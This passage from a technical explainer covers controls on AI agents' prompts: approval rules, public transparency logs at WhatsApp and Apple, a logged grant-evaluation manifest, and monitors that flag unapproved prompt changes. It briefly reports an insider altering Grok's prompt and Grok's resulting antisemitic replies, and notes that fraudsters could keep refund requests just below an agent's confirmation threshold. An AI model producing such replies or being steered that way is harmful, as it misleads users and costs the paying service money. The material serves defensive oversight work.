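
### Emergency changes

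Strict approval can leave a harmful prompt in service while people look for a second reviewer. The payment service can avoid this by requiring less approval for changes that only tighten the policy:

| Change | Approvals | When it takes effect | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a prompt | One person | At once | It doesn't lapse |
| Add a prompt | Two people | After one hour | With the policy's normal expiry |
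| Add a prompt in an emergency | One person | At once, for refunds up to $50 | After four hours |
| Change the list of approvers | Two people | After one day | With the policy's normal expiry |

These periods are examples, and a service with staff on call all night could choose shorter ones. One person could misuse the first row to stop all refunds, but the outage would be obvious and easy to reverse. Wrongly adding a prompt is worse, because money may be gone before anyone notices.

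The emergency approval needs an expiry date because people forget temporary exceptions once the emergency is over. The verifier should enforce that date and refuse a renewal signed by the same person alone. Credentials issued under the exception must expire with it. If the corrected prompt is sound, two approvers can add it in the normal way during those four hours.

### Public logs of accepted versions

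All these controls are internal to one company, so outsiders have to trust that it follows them. A public log lets others see which versions the company has accepted.

#### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Cloudflare, not Meta, keeps WhatsApp's log. Meta makes a new version acceptable in these steps:

1. It archives the new component for researchers.
2. It sends the component's hash to Cloudflare, which adds the hash to the log with a timestamp.
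3. Cloudflare returns a signature showing that it has logged the hash.
4. Meta stores this proof with the component and can put the component into service.
5. It releases the component to eligible researchers, unless it belongs to a private category. If the component contains security fixes that other companies haven't announced yet, the release may wait, typically for up to 90 days.

When the app connects to a server, it checks the hardware evidence, including the nonce, AMD's signatures and the minimum firmware versions. It then checks Cloudflare's signature for every component its policy requires. Each type of component has its own namespace, a separate section of the log, so a server can't pass off a proof for one type as a proof for another. Finally, the app checks that no proof has expired and no component is on the revocation list.

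The app accepts any version that Cloudflare has logged recently enough and that Meta hasn't revoked, so it doesn't need a list of accepted hashes. Meta can release a new system image every week without updating the policy in everyone's app.

Old versions stop being acceptable when they expire or are revoked. Proofs for the system image expire after weeks, and proofs for models after months, because Meta replaces models less often. The confidential virtual machines get the time from an authenticated source and track it with a hardware counter, so the host can't extend a proof by setting the clock back.

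If Meta releases a component by mistake, it can add it to a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. Cloudflare signs this list too, and each signature expires after 24 hours. The host passes the list to the virtual machine, so a dishonest host could withhold a new list and keep a revoked component in use until the old list's signature expired, for up to about a day.

Cloudflare's signature shows that it logged a hash, not that it reviewed the component. An insider at Meta who could submit hashes might still get a bad version accepted, but would leave an entry that others can find. Meta notes that the log does not use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that would expose any change to an old entry, as Rebound's does. So outsiders have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite the log, or keep their own copies.

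#### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for the model on a user's device. Apple says a device sends a request only to a server whose software appears in a public log. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) identifies the program on iPhones and Macs that validates the server's evidence about its software. Apple also publishes the compiled server software, lets researchers run it in a virtual environment, and gives users a record on their devices of the software that handled their requests.

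Apple has published only part of the source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the compiled software from it. They can check that a server runs a logged program, but they have to analyse the compiled version to learn what the program does. In the published source code, for example, servers check the signature on a token that shows the user may use the service. But when Dittmar and colleagues overwrote the signature with zeros, the servers still processed the request. The researchers concluded that the check exists but appears to be inactive.

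This flaw doesn't expose users' messages, and a request still needs another valid token. But it shows that published source code is weak evidence of how a server behaves unless people can connect both the code and its settings to the logged hash.

#### A logged manifest for grant evaluation

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a public log of the policy's reference values for a public agency that uses a language model to help people score grant applications. When the agency adopts its evaluation policy, it signs a manifest containing hashes of the approved model, scoring criteria, prompt template and software, and publishes it in the log. Each evaluation then produces a signed record of the configuration used, the application and the scores.

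If an applicant appeals, an auditor can compare the record with the manifest to detect whether the agency used different criteria. The agency can't replace the manifest afterwards without leaving a trace in the log. It could still log a strict manifest and a lenient one in advance and choose between them for each applicant, so the rules should allow only one manifest at a time for each funding round.

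Bicakci sees a conflict of interest in the agency maintaining its own manifest, and prefers an independent custodian, such as a regulator. The same separation would have mattered at xAI, though there it would have applied to one employee rather than a whole organisation. The proposal is a design with no working system, and it doesn't claim that attested criteria are fair.

### If the log shows a bad approval too late

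Logging a prompt change doesn't stop the agent from issuing refunds under the new prompt. If an insider approves a harmful prompt at 3:15 am and nobody reads the log until 9 am, the agent has had almost six hours to pay fraudsters. At 20 large refunds an hour, that is about 115 payments.

Automatic monitoring can catch an unapproved change much sooner. A program at the payment service can compare every new log entry with the service's own approval records and raise an alarm if an entry has no matching approval. The program doesn't need to understand the prompt. If it runs every five minutes and cancels the affected credentials, the agent can pay at most about two large refunds before the alarm. A similar program at xAI could have flagged a prompt with no completed review, if the employee couldn't also edit the review records.

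Requiring an entry to be in the log for an hour before the verifier accepts it would prevent even those two payments. Urgent corrections would use the emergency path, with its $50 limit. Checking the log still wouldn't reveal a harmful prompt that two careless people had approved through the proper process, because the records would match, so someone would have to read the prompt itself.

### Publishing the prompt or only its hash

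After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so the public could review every change. But Willison points out that one of the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies in July was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommends updating it automatically with each deployment.

Automatic updates still wouldn't prove to outsiders that the public copy is complete. If xAI's machines had reported a hash of Grok's finished instructions in July, anyone could have hashed the published text and noticed the mismatch.

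Publishing can also help people exploit an agent. Bicakci argues that applicants who know the scoring criteria could write for the model instead of improving their research. A refund agent's prompt might reveal the amount above which the agent asks for confirmation, and fraudsters could then stay just below it. Meta keeps its system prompts and models private, but their hashes go into the same log as the software.

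Publishing only a hash still commits the retailer to one text. If an auditor later asks for prompt 15, the retailer can't substitute a more careful version, because the hashes wouldn't match. To prevent people from guessing a short prompt and checking the guess against the hash, the retailer can hash the prompt together with a long random number and give the auditor both the prompt and the number.

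Publishing the full prompt seems worth the risk for a chatbot that discusses politics with the public, because a hidden instruction would mislead its users. For the refund agent, the payment service bears the loss and needs the full text, while the hash is enough for the public. The retailer could publish the rule that large refunds need confirmation but keep the threshold private. The payment service would still have to read the whole prompt, because an unpublished sentence could override the published rule.
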